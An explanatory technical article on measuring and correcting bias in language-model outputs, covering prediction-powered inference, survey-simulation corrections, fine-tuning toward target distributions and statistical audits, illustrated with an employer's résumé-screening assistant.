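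Each new word can therefore reveal something about the group or about the sentiment, as long as it doesn't reveal both. A model can write "she" if that doesn't make criticism more likely, and it can write "brilliant" if that word is equally likely after "he". Liu, Wang and colleagues report more fluent text for a given level of fairness on three models with up to seven billion weights. Their method must estimate both quantities and adjust some of the model's weights before every word, so it needs full access to the model and a lot of computation. The theorem covers only groups that the generated text itself mentions. If the group appears only in the prompt, the reply can be entirely negative without violating the condition, so the method includes a separate correction for that case.

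These methods don't determine when a group is relevant. Anderson and colleagues steer the infection model away from race but keep the child's sex as a predictor, a choice based on medicine. The employer has to make a similar choice. If university B teaches in French and the job requires French, hiding the university's name removes a good reason for praise. Replacing the name with "a French-speaking university" would keep the qualification and hide most of the reputation.

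## Correcting the answers afterwards with a sample of human responses

If the employer only needs a figure, such as the share of candidates whom recruiters would invite to an interview, the assistant can stay as it is. Recruiters judge a small sample of the résumés that the assistant has judged. The employer then uses the difference between the recruiters' judgments and the assistant's to correct the assistant's figure.

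### Subtracting the average error

Suppose the assistant is asked whether to interview each of 1,000 candidates based on their résumés, and answers yes for 62 percent. Recruiters and the assistant then both judge another 100 résumés, picked at random from the same pool. The assistant answers yes for 60 percent of these and the recruiters for 51 percent. The assistant's rate is 9 points too high by the recruiters' standard, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9, or 53 percent.

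This is the simplest case of a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call *Prediction-Powered Inference*, and that survey statisticians had long known as the difference estimator. With $N$ model answers $f(\tilde X_i)$ and $n$ cases for which there is both a model answer $f(X_j)$ and a human answer $Y_j$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j) - Y_j\big)$$

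The recruiters' answers alone would give 51 percent. The other 2 points come from the larger sample, where the assistant answered yes slightly more often. This suggests that the 100 résumés were a little weaker than the rest.

The method makes no assumption about how good the model is, but it requires that both sets of résumés come from the same population and that nobody used the 100 human answers to choose the model or the prompt. It also treats the human answers as the truth, so the 53 percent is an estimate of what these recruiters would do, including any effect of their prejudices.

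A confidence interval shows how much the model's answers have helped. At the 95 percent level it is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the disagreements and $\hat\sigma^2_f$ the variance of the model's answers. If the assistant was too generous on 12 of the 100 résumés and too strict on 3, the result is 53 percent plus or minus 8 points. The recruiters' answers alone give 51 plus or minus 10, so the assistant has added a little precision. But the same 9-point difference could come from 29 résumés on which the assistant was too generous and 20 on which it was too strict. Its answers would then be almost unrelated to the recruiters', and the margin would grow to 14 points, worse than ignoring the assistant.

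Treating the 1,000 uncorrected answers as if people had given them would produce 62 percent plus or minus 3, an interval that is narrow and probably wrong. More model answers would narrow the interval without correcting the error. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) therefore limit the number of simulated answers, choosing it so that the intervals contain the human value at the intended rate, on average over many questions. This number is a rough measure of how many people the model can substitute for.

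### How much weight the model deserves

A tuned version of the method, *PPI++* (2023), guards against a useless model by giving its answers a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average human answer, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the model's averages on the large and small samples. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 gives the human average. The software chooses the weight that minimizes the estimated variance. For the assistant that disagreed on 15 résumés, that weight is about 0.66, which gives an estimate of 52 percent plus or minus 7. For the assistant that disagreed on 49, the weight is close to zero.

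Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested both versions in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They simulated answers to three American survey questions, on diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, using four small models and four prompting or training methods. The uncorrected averages were off by 35 to 86 percent, depending on the method. With 100 human answers, the plain correction reduced the error to between 7 and 19 percent, but its estimates varied more than the average of the human answers alone. The tuned correction reduced the error to between 3 and 5 percent.

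The weights on the simulated answers were only about 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions, so nearly all of the improvement came from the 100 people. Adding the simulated answers helped as much as collecting 1 to 7 percent more human answers would have on average, and 14 percent more in the best case.

*PPI++* promises intervals that always improve on those from human answers alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only for large samples, whereas people mostly want the method when human answers are scarce. The weight is itself an estimate from the same few answers, and errors in it add noise. For normally distributed data, the tuned correction helps only if the correlation between the model's and the human answers exceeds

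$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

which is 0.10 for 100 human answers and 0.24 for 20. Using the same answers to set the weight and to compute the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the human sample in half, and setting the weight for each half with the other, avoids this but raises the correlation the model needs.

### Why ask the model many times?

All of these corrections need human answers to the question being studied. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, aim to predict human answers that nobody has collected. They train a small neural network on questions that people have already answered. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the question, a description of the respondent if available, and the language model's answers. They don't change the language model itself.

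Earlier methods of this kind usually based the correction on a single model answer to each question. Jiang and Liu point out that this wastes cheap data, since asking a model the same question ten times costs almost nothing, while asking a person ten times is expensive and annoying. Repeated answers also contain information that their average loses. A model that answers 3, 3, 3, 3 on a five-point scale has the same average as one that answers 1, 5, 1, 5, but the second pattern may indicate that the question divides people.

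They first tried the idea on invented data. Each case had a hidden average $\mu$ and an ambiguity $a$ between 0 and 1. Eight "model answers" were random numbers around $\mu$, more spread out when $a$ was high, and the "human answer" was

$$y^* = \mu + a + \mu a$$

A network given one model answer had an average squared error of 0.330. The error fell to 0.148 with the mean of eight answers and to about 0.077 with all eight. The spread of the answers shows how ambiguous the case is, and averaging removes that information. But when the human answer was simply $\mu$, the mean did as well as the full list. In the harder version, six summary figures, such as the variance and the extremes, did as well as the full list, so the network needs the information about spread more than the raw answers.

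Jiang and Liu also prove that the full list can never be worse in principle. If $R$ is the lowest achievable squared error and $m$ the best possible prediction from the given inputs, then

$$R_{\text{summary}} - R_{\text{all}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{summary}})^2\big] \ge 0$$

The theorem is about ideal predictors, but a real network learns from limited data, and extra inputs make it more likely to fit noise.

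### Three benchmarks

The tests on real data used three datasets: Twin-2K-500, a survey of 2,058 Americans; OpinionQA, a collection of opinion polls; and EEDI, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions for schoolchildren. In the population task, the network predicted the average human answer to a new question from 50 GPT-4o answers, each given in the role of a different person. In the individual task, it predicted one respondent's answer from the answers of eight models. The table gives the average error in steps of the answer scale, so 0.62 is a little over half the distance between adjacent options. Jiang and Liu describe these errors as points on a scale from 0 to 100, but their accuracy figures fit only if 100 points equal one step.

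| | Uncorrected model | Human data only | One model answer | Mean of answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Population** | | | | | |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.620 | 0.674 | 0.625 | 0.572 | 0.347 |
| OpinionQA | 0.621 | 0.468 | 0.443 | 0.355 | 0.305 |
| EEDI | 0.617 | 0.384 | 0.362 | 0.307 | 0.256 |
| **Individual** | | | | | |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.585 | 0.476 | 0.461 | 0.453 | 0.442 |
| OpinionQA | 0.890 | 0.685 | 0.691 | 0.702 | 0.653 |
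| EEDI | 0.345 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 0.110 | 0.101 |

The full list reduced the error by 44 to 58 percent in the population task, compared with the uncorrected model. In the individual task, it reduced the error by 71 percent on EEDI, but by only 24 percent on Twin-2K-500 and 27 percent on OpinionQA.

Using only human data, without any model answers, the network reduced the EEDI error from 0.345 to 0.105, which is nearly all of the 71 percent reduction. Adding eight model answers brought the error to 0.101. The training and test sets were random splits of respondent-question pairs, so most test questions had already appeared in training with other respondents' answers. A network can therefore do well by learning how people usually answer each question.

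In the EEDI data, each "individual" is actually a group of pupils. Jiang and Liu grouped pupils by gender, age and whether they received extra school funding, and predicted each group's average answer. Averages vary less than single answers and are easier to predict. They are also hard to interpret here, because the options A to D have no order, and a group split evenly between A and C gets the same average as one that unanimously chose B. The smaller gains on the two surveys are a better guide to what the method does for individual people.

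The population results are stronger evidence for using many model answers. On questions that were new to the network, the full list beat human data alone by a third to a half, though the Twin-2K-500 figure comes from only 21 test questions. Some of the gain on Twin-2K-500 may also come from the network learning which simulated people's answers to rely on, rather than from the spread of answers, because each place in the list of 50 generally belongs to the same simulated person from question to question.

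Pooling up to 400 answers from eight models raised the error on OpinionQA from 0.305 to 0.409, although similar pooling lowered it on Twin-2K-500. The correction also made one good model, GLM-4.7, slightly worse, raising its error on Twin-2K-500 from 0.347 to 0.368.

The most important result for matching a distribution is in the paper's appendix, which shows that the correction doesn't always help. On OpinionQA, the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real individual answers rose slightly after the correction, from 0.764 to 0.769. Training on squared error rewards predictions near the average, which can leave out the people at the extremes. The distance fell on the other two benchmarks, from 0.354 to 0.336 on Twin-2K-500 and from 0.429 to 0.171 on EEDI.

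### Reweighting the model's answers

Reweighting targets the distribution directly. The analyst keeps the model's answers but counts some more than others, until the weighted shares match a human sample. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a version by Leng and colleagues that combines outputs from different personas, prompts and model versions. If $P_k$ is the distribution from source $k$ and $H$ the human one, the weights solve

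$$\min_w \; D\Big(\sum_k w_k P_k,\; H\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_k \ge 0, \;\; \sum_k w_k = 1$$

for some measure of distance $D$. The calculation resembles Multi-Perspective Fusion, except that here the human reference is real and the weights apply to answers that already exist. It has the same limit too, since no weights can produce a share outside the range of the sources' own shares.

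Large corrections, even when possible, make other estimates less precise. *Answering the persona* also reports that Gemini chose "quite interested" in 79.7 percent of its simulated answers about interest in politics, while 33.2 percent of people did. To match people, each "quite interested" answer would have to count as 0.42 of an answer and each of the others as 3.3. With those weights, 1,000 simulated respondents would give estimates of anything else about them only about as precise as 430 equally weighted ones would.

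Reweighting can't supply answers that the models never gave. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tried to rebuild the respondents of 63 published experiments from archived model answers, but the models had often left out extreme responses, so reweighting alone couldn't reproduce the reported spread. The researchers then changed some of the simulated scores, making as few edits as possible. These edits gave the right average and spread, but the edited answers came from neither a model nor a person.

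Correcting answers with a human sample doesn't guarantee an improvement. The reweighting in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* helped in one family of economic games but made no detectable difference in games where players contribute to a shared fund.

### Small, skewed and outdated samples

A human sample large enough to correct a model's answers well may also be large enough to replace the model. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean model EXAONE answer questions about digital services as about 8,000 invented Koreans. They compared the answers with a national survey within each of 14 sex and age groups. The average error was 18.3 percentage points for Gemini and 15.1 for EXAONE.

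Gemini greatly underestimated older people's use of several services, so subtracting a single average error for each question lowered its error only to 14.2 points. A correction that could vary with age and sex, fitted to 2,598 real respondents, lowered Gemini's error to 4.9 points and EXAONE's to 4.4. But the shares among those 2,598 people, used directly without a model, had an error of only 3.6 points. The corrected panel was more accurate than a careful estimate from the human answers alone only when the sample had fewer than roughly 250 to 860 people, depending on the model, and then by at most 2.3 points.

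Unrepresentative samples are more dangerous because the confidence interval doesn't reflect this error. Suppose half of the employer's résumés come from each university, and the assistant's excess is 18 points for A and zero for B, which averages to 9. If 80 of the 100 résumés that recruiters judge happen to be from A, the measured excess is about 14 points, and the corrected estimate is 48 percent instead of 53. The employer can fix this by weighting the two universities equally, but only because it knows which university each résumé came from. A sample of unusually strict recruiters would be harder to detect.

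Corrections also go out of date. In the Korean survey, the share of people who had used generative AI rose from 13.7 percent in 2024 to 31.6 percent in 2025. Gemini's estimate was 26 points too high for the first year and 5 points too high for the second. Subtracting the 2024 error from the 2025 estimate would have given about 11 percent, which is far worse than no correction. Across the questions, Kim and Cho's 2024 correction still reduced Gemini's 2025 error from 20.2 to 12.0 points, but using the 2024 survey results unchanged would have given an error of 6.7 points.

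A correction depends even on how the question is worded. When Kim and Cho replaced a confusing term in a question about short videos, the share of Gemini's answers reporting their use rose from 32 to 77 percent. A correction fitted to the old wording would be useless for the new one. *Validating language models as study participants* argues more generally that success on some tasks is weak evidence of success on related ones, and recommends collecting human and model answers for the task at hand.

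### Scores can change, but the text stays the same

These methods can correct an average, a predicted score or the results of a simulated survey, but not the text a user reads. Krsteski and colleagues note that the generated responses remain biased after the estimate has been fixed. If the assistant writes a dismissive comment about a graduate of B, a better estimate of how often it does so doesn't help that graduate.

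A correction that fixes the average can also make the estimates for one group less accurate. Krsteski and colleagues applied a single correction to a model's estimates of how much people eat. The error for men fell from 13.9 to 8.7 percent, but the error for women rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent, because the correction also shifted the women's estimates, which had been closer to the truth.

If the assistant produces a numerical score, the employer can correct it before a hiring manager sees it. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking of candidates or the gap between the universities. To close the gap, the employer needs a separate correction for each university, and therefore a sample of human responses for each. With 50 résumés per university and disagreements as frequent as in the first example, each correction would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

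## Fine-tuning a model towards a target distribution

Someone who controls a model's weights can train it further until its answers occur at the target rates. This takes more work than writing a prompt, and it builds the same target into the model for every user. It is worth considering when prompting fails, which often happens when the prompt only states the target rates.

Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, asked models for the gender of people in 39 British and American occupations, and for the race and mood of people in the American ones. They used 100 wordings of each question. The target was either the workforce statistics or an equal share for each answer. The error is the average absolute difference between an answer's share and its target, so 0.10 for gender means that the share of women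 is off by 10 percentage points. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| | Gender UK, workforce | Gender UK, even | Gender US, workforce | Gender US, even | Race, even | Sentiment, even | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.132 | 0.308 | 0.130 | 0.306 | 0.319 | 0.405 | 0.267 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.209 | 0.331 | 0.231 | 0.409 | 0.240 | 0.444 | 0.311 |
| Preference training | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.177 | 0.500 | 0.264 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
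| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.144 | 0.080 | 0.247 | 0.051 | 0.123 | 0.162 | 0.135 |
| Control token | 0.093 | 0.046 | 0.086 | 0.061 | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.085 |

Stating the target made the average error worse. For sentiment, the error was 0.444, the highest possible with three equal targets, which means the model gave the same sentiment every time. As in the earlier sampling tests, the model can't keep count across separate requests. If it responds to "90 percent should be men" with the most likely answer each time, it produces 100 percent men.

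In the last row, the trained model's average error of 0.046 for the British occupations against an even gender target is close to the best possible. With 100 answers per occupation, even a perfect sampler would have an average error of about 0.040. The gains were smaller for the workforce targets, which the untrained model already matched better. Ordinary fine-tuning nearly doubled the error for the American workforce target.

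### A control token drawn at the target rate

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on example answers in the target proportions. If the target for an occupation is 99 percent men, 99 of its 100 examples describe men. Jiang and colleagues put a control token in front of each example, such as "0" for a man and "1" for a woman. When the trained model receives a prompt, the software reads the probabilities of these tokens and draws one, and the model writes the rest.

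The first part of the training loss acts only on that draw. If $P^*(a)$ is the target share of attribute $a$ and $\tau_a$ its control token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_a P^*(a) \ln \frac{P^*(a)}{P_\theta(\tau_a \mid x)}$$

Women make up 21 percent of American software developers. If the model gives the token for women a probability of 0.08, the loss is about 0.08 nats. The loss reaches zero only when that probability is 0.21.

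A correct draw is useless if the text ignores it, so a second loss is meant to make the text follow the token. It uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which labels each example as desirable or undesirable on its own instead of comparing two answers. Let $R$ be the logarithm of how much likelier an example has become since training began, and $z_0$ a reference level. The loss is one minus the example's value, which is

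$$v = \begin{cases} \sigma(\beta(R - z_0)) & \text{if desirable} \\ \sigma(\beta(z_0 - R)) & \text{if undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so an example already far on the correct side has little further influence.

The KL loss reduces error more than the KTO loss does. Removing the KL loss raised Qwen2.5-7B's average error from 0.085 to about 0.26, while removing the KTO loss raised it only to about 0.12. Nearly all of that second increase came from the American workforce target.

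These tests prompt the model for the attribute directly, which few users do. When the models wrote stories about a day in someone's working life, Qwen2.5-7B's average error fell only from 0.33 to 0.31. All of the improvement was in sentiment, and the gender errors barely changed. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the model's associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in long texts. The training examples may also contribute, because an undesirable example pairs the other gender's token with a text that matches that token. The KTO loss therefore never directly penalizes a token for a man followed by a story about a woman.

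### Why preference training can settle on one gender

Developers commonly train models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Jiang and colleagues tested direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard version of this method. On every test with an even gender target, all four of their models ended with an error of 0.500 because they gave only one gender for each occupation.

Pairs are a poor way to describe proportions. Suppose a share $q$ of the pairs for an occupation prefers a man to a woman. The DPO loss is lowest when

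$$\frac{\pi(\text{man})}{\pi(\text{woman})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{man})}{\pi_0(\text{woman})} \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to it. At a common setting of 0.1, a target of 60 percent men multiplies the odds of a man by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that started at even odds would then answer "man" 98 percent of the time. With an even target the factor is 1, so the ideal solution would keep whatever imbalance the model had before.

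The formula doesn't explain why training towards the even targets ended with a single gender. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to DPO widening the margin between the two answers in each pair, which can upset a delicate balance between genders.

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak et al., 2023) offers a related explanation. Training on rewards with a penalty for leaving the original model is equivalent to minimising KL(trained model ‖ target), where the target is the original model exponentially reweighted to favour texts with high rewards. This order tolerates missing answers, and it produced the least varied text in a test that rewarded positive sentiment. But the order alone doesn't cause the collapse. When Go and colleagues gave GPT-2 an explicit target of half the biographies being about women, the same order came closest to it,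 though apparently with less variety in the text. Preference pairs don't provide such an explicit target.

### Rewarding the answers that are too rare

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to draw from distributions described in the prompt. For a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678 before training and 0.041 after, which is still about eight times the target.

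They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to one prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Scoring the whole group on how well it matches the target fails, because every answer gets the same reward and none is above average. Arabi and colleagues instead reward each answer $x_i$ by

$$A_i = 2\big(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

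where $q$ is the target and $\hat p_{-i}$ the share of the other answers in the group that are the same as this one.

Take the employer's target of 10 percent negative, 45 percent neutral and 45 percent positive comments, and suppose the assistant writes 21 comments in response to one prompt:

| | Target | Comments | Share of the other 20 | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
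| Negative | 0.10 | 4 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Neutral | 0.45 | 11 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Positive | 0.45 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Positive comments are too rare, so the update makes them more likely and the other two less likely. The comment being scored is left out of the count because including it would push the model slightly towards fewer distinct answers. The size of the reward also matters, because training with groups of 64 and a reward that recorded only "too rare" or "too common" would push an outcome with a target of 0.001 up to about 0.011.

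Arabi and colleagues tested the model on 100 distributions from five families that it had not seen in training. They measured error as the total variation distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would have by chance. Without training, the median error was 0.589. The best method that did not change the weights used knowledge of the answer to choose the ideal temperature for each distribution, and it removed only 19 percent of the error. Training with the reward removed 36 percent and took about an hour on one GPU.

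Fitting the model directly to the stated probabilities did almost as well as the reward on the new families, with a median of 0.406 against 0.376, and better on the families used in training. But it lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58 to 48 percent and a score for following instructions from 51 to 28 percent. Training with the reward barely changed either score.

A second round of training used stated survey results and draws of coloured balls from an urn. It removed 61 to 72 percent of the error on a task about book preferences, which was not included in the training. When the researchers deleted the probabilities from the prompts, so that the model had to infer them from a respondent's country or the contents of the urn, the training still removed 56 to 69 percent. General knowledge scores dropped by 2.1 points this time.

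A reward can't directly encourage an answer that never appears in the group. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they trained Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems in five languages, with a set share of solutions in each. The model wrote almost everything in English, so they first fine-tuned it on examples in all five languages. When they then rewarded only correct solutions, the model came to answer mostly in Chinese on one set of problems and mostly in Spanish on another. Adding a reward for languages the model used too little moved the shares towards the target. When the target shares were unequal, rewards derived from KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence brought the model closer to them than a reward based on the plain difference between actual and target shares.

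The employer should change this set-up before using it. All 21 comments in the example answer one prompt, so they could all be about the same candidate. The reward would then teach the assistant to praise and criticise that person at random. The employer would have to count comments across different candidates and add a reward for judging each one well.

### Balancing easy and hard occupations

A KL loss averaged over many occupations pays most attention to those that are furthest from their targets. Shrestha and Srinivasan tried to even this out with an adaptive loss. They sorted occupations into male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced, and divided each group's current loss by a running average of its past losses:

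$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_c = \frac{\mathcal{L}_c}{\mu_c + \alpha_c}, \qquad \mu_c \leftarrow \beta \mu_c + (1-\beta)\mathcal{L}_c$$

The small constant $\alpha_c$ prevents division by zero and slightly adjusts the size of the updates. Group losses of 0.20 and 0.02 both end up near 1, so neither group dominates. Another weight is meant to slow down groups with unstable losses, but at the divergences in the paper, its built-in limits would fix it at 0.8 for groups far from the target and 1 for the others.

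When the target was an even split, the plain KL loss removed over 98 percent of the measured bias in three older models that fill in missing words. Workforce targets were harder to match. With the adaptive loss, the average divergence fell by 54 percent in Llama 3.2 3B and by 57 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. For balanced occupations, the divergence rose slightly, from 0.001 to 0.004 and 0.003 respectively, which is still very close to the target. The models' ability to predict ordinary text declined by 1 to 6 percent.

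The adaptive part of the loss contributed little to the overall reduction in bias. Compared with the plain loss, it increased the reduction by two or three percentage points in two of the three older models and made it slightly smaller in the third. It mainly changed which occupations benefited. In one model, the reduction for female-dominated jobs rose from 43 to 57 percent. Shrestha and Srinivasan measured the probabilities the models assigned to short template sentences about men and women, so it is uncertain how far the results would carry over to stories.

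### Practising on mathematical distributions

Training data for sampling can be very easy to produce. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given centre and width. They fine-tuned twelve models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights on 24 kinds of distribution and tested them on 12 others.

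One version of the fine-tuning gave the model the correct probability of every possible next token, while the other only showed it many numbers drawn from the distribution. They worked about equally well, each reducing the error by a median factor of two to four.

Training also made answers in ordinary language more varied. When asked for things like a random city or animal, the original Qwen3-14B gave a different answer 11 percent of the time, and the version trained on exact probabilities did so 49 percent of the time. This doesn't show that the answers match any baseline, because nobody had specified how often each city should appear. The training transferred less consistently to writing multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A to D. Most models improved, but Llama 3.2 3B moved further from an even spread, and seven models produced fewer usable questions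 after training on exact probabilities.

The clearest decline was in arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short, direct answers may discourage the step-by-step reasoning that arithmetic problems require.

### Learning from surveys

Survey data provide a human baseline for thousands of questions. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) collected 3,362 questions and about 70,000 answer distributions from American demographic groups. They trained models to reproduce these distributions by minimising the KL divergence KL(human ‖ model).

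On OpinionQA topics that were not in the training data, fine-tuning Llama 3 70B reduced its Wasserstein distance from people's answers to 0.094, compared with 0.138 for the best prompt. On a survey by a different organisation, the distance fell from 0.160 to 0.096. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.178 and 0.208, and a fresh sample of real respondents about 0.03 on both. Fine-tuning therefore closed roughly 40 to 50 percent of the gap between the best prompt and a real survey. These distances are averages, and training on group shares can still lose the differences between groups, as Ma and colleagues found.

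If someone has already surveyed a sample of people on a question, a model is useful only if it comes closer to the full results than that sample does. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* makes this comparison on five large surveys. The average distance from the full results was 0.135 for a training sample of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents. Qwen3-4B's distance was 0.808 before training and 0.121 after ordinary fine-tuning on the sample, so most of the apparent improvement came from copying data the researchers already had.

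The method in the paper's title lowered the distance further, to 0.106. After ordinary fine-tuning, it estimates how answers shift when a single background trait changes, for example from rural to urban. It pools this shift over many pairs of groups and uses it to correct the estimates for the smaller group in each pair. Estimates for a group with a dozen respondents can therefore draw on data from much larger groups. The researchers estimate that the method needs 53 to 69 percent less survey data for the same accuracy. The advantage shrinks when the sample is large, or when the model predicts a population where traits affect opinions differently.

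### Drawing the attribute outside the model

Software can do much of this without any training by choosing an attribute and stating it in the prompt. To get heart-failure cases with equally many men and women, it can tell the model that the patient is a woman in 500 randomly chosen prompts and a man in the other 500. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) does the same for short biographies, adding the gender to the user's message. This method works with models accessed through an API, and anyone can change the target quickly.

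Jiang and colleagues built their training examples to fixed counts in much the same way, but they did not compare such prompts with their trained model. That comparison would have been most useful for stories, since a model told that the nurse is a man will usually write about a man. Baldelli and colleagues concede that when a distribution is specified explicitly, a random number generator is exact and takes less compute. Coins and dice are therefore useful for testing a training method, but they don't justify training a model.

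When attributes are correlated in the reference population, the software has to draw them together. If the women are older than the men, for example, drawing age and gender separately gives the right share of each but the wrong combinations. Mentioning an attribute can also change the rest of the text. A model told that a surgeon is a woman may write about being a woman in surgery.

*Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) avoids this by querying the model repeatedly and adjusting only the mix of attributes, so texts about women stay as varied as the model would normally make them. This approach has the same goal as the exponential reweighting described earlier and, like that method, needs many drafts when the desired attribute is rare.

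External draws fail when nobody can list the possible answers or state their shares in advance. They are also hard to use in a general chatbot, because the software would have to recognise every request that leaves a person's gender open and find a target for it. Fine-tuning the model can help in some of these cases. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on British occupations only. Its error against the workforce shares for American occupations also fell, from 0.130 to 0.078, so it had learned something general about which jobs employ more women.

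A random draw is also wrong when the feature is a judgement about a real person. Telling the assistant to be positive about a random 45 percent of candidates would produce the right shares, but the comments would be unrelated to the résumés. Fine-tuning on comments that recruiters wrote without seeing the university's name would at least give the assistant examples of how a comment should depend on the candidate.

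## Checking that the correction worked and did no other damage

A correction may close the gap between universities A and B on the résumés the employer used to develop it but fail on others. It may also close the gap by making every comment useless. The employer should therefore run the assistant with and without the correction on résumés that were not used to choose or fit it.

### New questions, wordings and languages

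A correction usually looks better on the questions used to fit it than on new ones. Even on new questions of the same type, the KL divergence of sampled Multi-Perspective Fusion from the recruiter baseline was more than three times as high as on the fitted questions, though the smaller sample may explain part of that.

A new task is a harder test of a correction. Gallegos and colleagues sharply reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias score with a follow-up message, but the message did not reduce bias when Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tried it on Llama 3 8B in *Bias after Prompting*. Each of their test sentences contains two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to say which person the pronoun refers to. Bias here is the absolute difference between how often the model chooses an occupation when the pronoun is "he" and when it is "she", averaged over 40 occupations. It was 27.8 points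 with an ordinary prompt and 29.6 with the follow-up message. Both the model and the task had changed, so either could explain the different result.

How well a correction works also depends on the length of the text. *BiasFreeBench* compares four prompting and four training methods on seven models. In one method, the model first rewrites the user's prompt to remove bias and then answers the new version. This raised the share of acceptable answers by up to 45 percentage points on short multiple-choice questions, but by at most 14 in five-turn conversations, where the rewriting sometimes changed what the user had asked.

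An auditor cannot assume that a model treats people fairly just because its prompt tells it to. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a grading prompt explicitly told two models not to penalise grammar, spelling or informal language. Both models still penalised them, with effects ranging from medium to very large.

The employer should try several wordings of the prompt and report the worst result as well as the average. It should also run a separate test in each language in which candidates apply, and check the classifier in that language. A placeholder that hides a candidate's gender in English may not hide it in French, where adjectives often reveal it.

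### How many outputs are enough?

To estimate a share $p$ to within a margin $m$ at the 95 percent level, the auditor needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

independent outputs. For a share near 50 percent and a margin of 5 points, that is 385. For a share near 10 percent it is 139.

The measured gap between two groups has a wider margin of error than either group's share. With 385 comments on each university, the margin on the gap is 7 points, and reducing it to 5 takes 769 comments on each. If a test finds no significant difference, the employer still can't conclude that the gap has gone. If the largest acceptable gap is 5 points, the whole confidence interval should lie between −5 and 5. With 385 comments per university, even a measured gap of zero fails this requirement, because the interval runs from −7 to 7. With 1,600 per university, any measured gap up to about 1.5 points passes.

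These numbers are for independent comments. If the assistant writes ten comments on each résumé, and comments on the same résumé have a correlation of 0.3, the required number grows by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.3$, or 3.7, from 385 comments to about 1,425, on 143 résumés. Using more résumés with fewer comments on each reduces the total number of comments needed.

Running both versions of the assistant on the same résumés makes changes easier to detect. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, do this with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the result changed. If $b$ results changed in one direction and $c$ in the other, the test statistic is

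$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose a correction turns 50 neutral or negative comments positive and 30 positive comments neutral or negative. McNemar's statistic is (50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5, which is above the usual threshold of 3.84. Random instability would produce changes in both directions about equally often, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Other biases and combined groups

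Chand and colleagues ran 160 debiasing experiments, each targeting bias on one of four dimensions (gender, race, religion or professions), and then measured all four. Their main score combines how coherent the model is with how evenly it balances stereotyped and counter-stereotyped continuations. The score improved significantly on the targeted dimension in 20.6 percent of the experiments. It worsened significantly in 31.5 percent of the measurements on the other dimensions.

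The comparison looks especially bad because the methods were weak. Editing the model's weights reduced the preference for stereotypes on the targeted dimension in 72.5 percent of runs, but the other three methods did so in only 35 to 45 percent, less than the roughly 50 percent expected from a method with random effects. The religion results rest on only 78 examples, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points.

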